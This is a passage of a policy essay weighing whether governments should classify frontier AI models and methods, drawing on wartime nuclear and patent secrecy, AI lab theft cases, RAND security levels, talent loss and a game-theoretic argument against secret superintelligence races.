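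If the best Chinese models become hosted services, a foreign bank that switched to one for fear that Washington would cut off its access to American models would face the same risk from Beijing. It could still download an older open model, but that model would be somewhat less capable.

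## Whether secrecy holds and what it costs

A classified model loses nearly all its customers, at home as well as abroad, so secrecy is justified only if it protects more than an export control does. Secrecy fails if a rival steals the secret or works it out independently.

### Graphite and the bomb

The best historical case for secrecy is still the graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940 and German physicists got wrong. A reactor's moderator slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and a good one absorbs few of them. The withheld paper reported how few neutrons the carbon in graphite absorbs. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the Germans ignored graphite for the rest of the war, and a shortage of heavy water, another moderator, kept them from doing key experiments.

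Secrecy kept an American paper from correcting the German mistake, though it didn't cause the mistake. A more careful measurement in Germany would have made the American secret useless. The secrecy also came too late to hide the main idea. Leo Szilard began asking colleagues to hold back results in February 1939, but the scientists did not agree that year, and physicists in several countries soon knew that a uranium bomb might be possible.

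The secrecy scheme that finally worked did fairly little harm to science. From June 1940 a committee reviewed papers on fission and sent the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Journals would publish them later with the original date, so the authors kept the credit. Another withheld paper described how to make plutonium in a reactor, which might have shown the Germans an easier route to a bomb.

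The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, had much stricter secrecy. Its head, General Leslie Groves, insisted that staff know only what they needed for their own jobs. Quist calls it one of the best-kept secrets of the war, and even in high office, few people knew its purpose before Hiroshima.

The Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, and Theodore Hall, a young American, separately passed on details of the plutonium design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two, but it still needed four years after the war to produce the plutonium and build the weapon. Similarly, an AI laboratory with a stolen training method still needs chips.

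### What laboratories can protect

The best-documented theft from an AI company required no hacking. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, puts the number of documents at more than 500. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

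The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. Neither theft involved the weights of a frontier model, and it is unclear how much either helped a rival. But known cases are a poor guide to the total number of thefts, because the most successful ones go undetected.

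Arnold cites a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government, on weaknesses that thieves and saboteurs could exploit. It describes one attack that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and another that could reconstruct a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption.

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack in their study. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied the scale to know-how and found 44. Each level adds to the measures below it:

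| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of added measures for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders |
| **2** | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training |
| **3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; limits on copying text and screens |
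| **4** | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated networks; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; remote work only from approved places |
| **5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cleared staff; no remote work; housing on site; nobody working across the most sensitive compartments |

Level 3 should stop thefts that use Ding's method. RAND defines Level 5 cautiously, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations by such states.

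Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants American laboratories to have the option of Level 5, informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were between Levels 2 and 3. A few had perhaps begun on Level 4, and some were much lower. That estimate is now 18 months old. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

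Progress toward Level 5 has mostly consisted of plans and standards. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to make it available, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of detailed requirements for data centres. If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, a typical laboratory could stop many criminals but probably not a leading intelligence service determined to steal its weights.

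Know-how is harder to protect than weights. A laboratory can keep weights on a few servers, and RAND's security Level 2 for weights already requires keeping them off laptops. But researchers remember training methods and discuss them in messages and meetings. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief can use a stolen method in several generations of models but needs chips and engineers to do so, whereas stolen weights are usable at once.

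### Rivals who find it themselves

Suppose a rival would discover a method independently after an average of D months, and would steal it after an average of L months. If either could happen at any time, at a steady rate, the secret lasts on average:

1 ÷ (1/D + 1/L) months

Aschenbrenner predicted that key methods would leak within 12 to 24 months, so L might be about 18. The table compares that rate of leaks with better security:

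| Average time to independent discovery | Leaks at Aschenbrenner's rate | Half as many leaks | No leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6 months** | 4.5 months | 5.1 months | 6 months |
| **36 months** | 12 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Perfect security keeps a secret for two years longer if nobody else is close to finding it, but only six weeks longer if others will soon discover it. The short measured lag between Chinese and American models suggests that many frontier methods are closer to the second case, although leaks may be one reason the lag is short.

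In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret and made little use of it at the time. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the same method in 1977 and later founded a company to sell it. Britain got almost no commercial benefit from its four-year lead.

In a similar coincidence, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how their researchers found the weaknesses, or exactly when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed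 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries came days or months apart. Two American companies with similar models are also more likely to make the same discovery at about the same time than an American company and a Chinese one. But Anthropic and OpenAI evidently expect others to catch up. They pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

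They are using secrecy to give defenders time, which makes sense even if the secrecy lasts only a few months. But it can't protect everything. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) cites the NSA as saying that American adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An adversary that finds the same weaknesses in 2028 may be able to read messages it copied in 2026.

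### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

The effect of secrecy on invention is hard to measure because governments tend to keep the most important inventions secret, and these would have had an unusual history even without secrecy. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, partly avoided this problem by studying American patent applications from the Second World War.

Under a law of July 1940, patent examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four government agencies, and one agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. An applicant under an order could not disclose the invention, receive a patent or appeal, but could offer it to the government. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 applications. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share was between a quarter and a third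 from 1942 to 1944. At the end of November 1945, the government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

Because of this mass release, an invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then examined whether those kept secret longer fared worse.

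Among companies without a wartime research contract, secret patents from 1945 were almost 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940. Citations roughly measure how much other inventors built on a patent. Most of the difference came from follow-on patents filed three or four years after the original, and it then faded. Secrecy apparently deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

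Companies also changed what they worked on. Those with a high share of secret patents in a field were more likely to stop patenting there, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was mainly among small companies and those without wartime research contracts. Some may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks this is not the main explanation, because if it were, large companies would have reacted more strongly than small ones.

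To examine sales, Gross searched five catalogues published by the chemical company Du Pont between 1938 and the mid-1950s for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference was gone by 1949. This evidence, from one company, fits a delay in selling the products better than a permanent loss.

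The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. Gross takes this as evidence that the policy worked, but the evidence can't rule out spying, because secrets passed to Moscow would not have appeared in print. Gross also left out patents from the Manhattan Project, which had the best-known leaks.

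Secrecy orders are much rarer now. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications. But agencies renew old orders, so the total in force has grown. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 in force at the end of September 2018, up from 5,321 in 2012. Of the 85 new orders in the 2018 fiscal year, 43 applied to inventors who were neither government employees nor contractors. The government does not publish its current criteria, so the public can't tell how many orders concern AI.

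### Who could still work on frontier models

Laboratories could lose many of their researchers if their work were classified. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They say up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born.

A citizens-only rule would exclude only some of a laboratory's foreign-born staff, because many immigrants have become citizens. If 700 of a laboratory's 1,000 engineers were born abroad and half of them are now citizens, the rule would exclude 350, which is still a very large loss. The rule would also go further than the June order against Anthropic, which did not cover lawful permanent residents.

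Citizenship is an imperfect test of loyalty. Szilard, who did the most to start nuclear secrecy, was a Hungarian refugee, while Hall, who helped break it, was born in New York. Thiergart thinks American security clearances take too long for the AI industry and wants a new way to vet foreign researchers who wish to help the United States.

Excluding people from sensitive work can also spread knowledge. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development. An AI researcher who loses a job in San Francisco can likewise take years of experience to a laboratory in Beijing, London or Paris.

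Staff who remained would find it harder to work together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which Level 5 would largely prevent. Thiergart expects that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. Quist lends this some support, writing that compartmentalisation significantly delayed work on the Manhattan Project at least once. It also allegedly contributed to a near-accident at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where enough material almost came together to start a chain reaction. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who can't see how another team trained a model may miss a danger that the team doesn't know how to recognise.

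### Outside checks

Publishing a result lets outsiders find mistakes in it. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check such an attack by running the code, at least against a weaker version of the scheme, and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. Anthropic published a subtler result about the AES cipher at the same time. Results of that kind are harder to check, and experts may need to examine whether a computer-checked proof proves the right claim.

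The public has to trust the two companies, and the government agencies they briefed, about the December discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which officials and technology companies issued warnings that seemed to conflict, and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. An American official eventually had to reassure people that nobody was draining their bank accounts.

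Publishing the methods would have ended much of the confusion but might have helped attackers, so withholding them was probably right. The companies and the government could have avoided some of the confusion without revealing any methods by releasing their joint explanation with the first warning instead of three days later.

### Sales and government money

The cost in sales depends on how many models a government classifies and for how long. As a rough guide, Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model, accounted for about a fifth of customer spending on the company's models in July 2026, according to Vercel's figures.

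If the government had classified only Fable 5, Anthropic would at first have lost less than a fifth of this revenue, because some customers would have used its older models instead. But the loss would have grown as competitors improved. Chinese open models usually catch up within a year, so a company that could never sell its newest models would soon have little to sell that customers couldn't download for free. A three-month delay in selling them would do much less harm.

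A laboratory might also have trouble selling anything from a Level 5 data centre. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a model could still serve customers at that level.

Defenders of secrecy are largely right that the public would lose few publications if laboratories' best methods became classified, because laboratories already hide them. But classification would slow the exchange of ideas inside the industry. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can move from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks. The engineer isn't allowed to hand over trade secrets but brings general experience of what works. Competitors can also choose to share sensitive information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies do this to detect distillation.

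Another reply is that the government could pay. Arnold describes public spending on security as a co-investment that would strengthen the leading laboratories financially. Gross's results give this some support, since secrecy had no detectable effect on how often later patents cited wartime research contractors' inventions. These contractors had a government customer and could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

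The government would have to pay far more than it does now. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four leading AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, while OpenAI reportedly had about $13 billion in revenue that year. The government would also have to decide which companies to pay. Large companies suffered less from secrecy in the war, and if only the largest laboratories got contracts, a startup with a classified discovery could have no customers and no compensation.

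### A secret project and its rivals

Aschenbrenner feared that secrecy would fail. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it could be dangerous even if it succeeded. They consider a government project to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept its supporters' assumptions that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that rival governments know this.

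If Chinese spies could get into an American project, China might keep pace and the United States would lose much of the benefit. If they couldn't, China would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent and might attack American data centres before the project was finished. A single heavily guarded site would also be an easier target than many ordinary ones.

Hiding the project's existence would avoid this choice, but Katzke and Futerman doubt a country could do it. A rival could watch electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. China might also hold off if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no spare time to make its system safe.

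They conclude that both countries would do better to hold back, provided each could trust the other. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table reverses these two numbers, but their explanation makes the order clear). If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when:

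10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

On these numbers, a country should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that its rival will too. But the numbers are invented, and a government that thought it could win safely would value racing alone much more highly.

The argument is strongest against the kind of project Aschenbrenner had in mind. It barely applies to classifying one training method or a set of cyber tests, which would be very unlikely to provoke a war. It also depends on a sudden leap in capability. If AI improves gradually and China stays within a year of the United States, neither country gets the decisive advantage that would justify an attack or a crash project.

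*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that lets each side verify that the other isn't building superintelligence. A government could probably let inspectors count chips and measure electricity while keeping its weights and training methods secret, but it would have to reveal where its data centres are.
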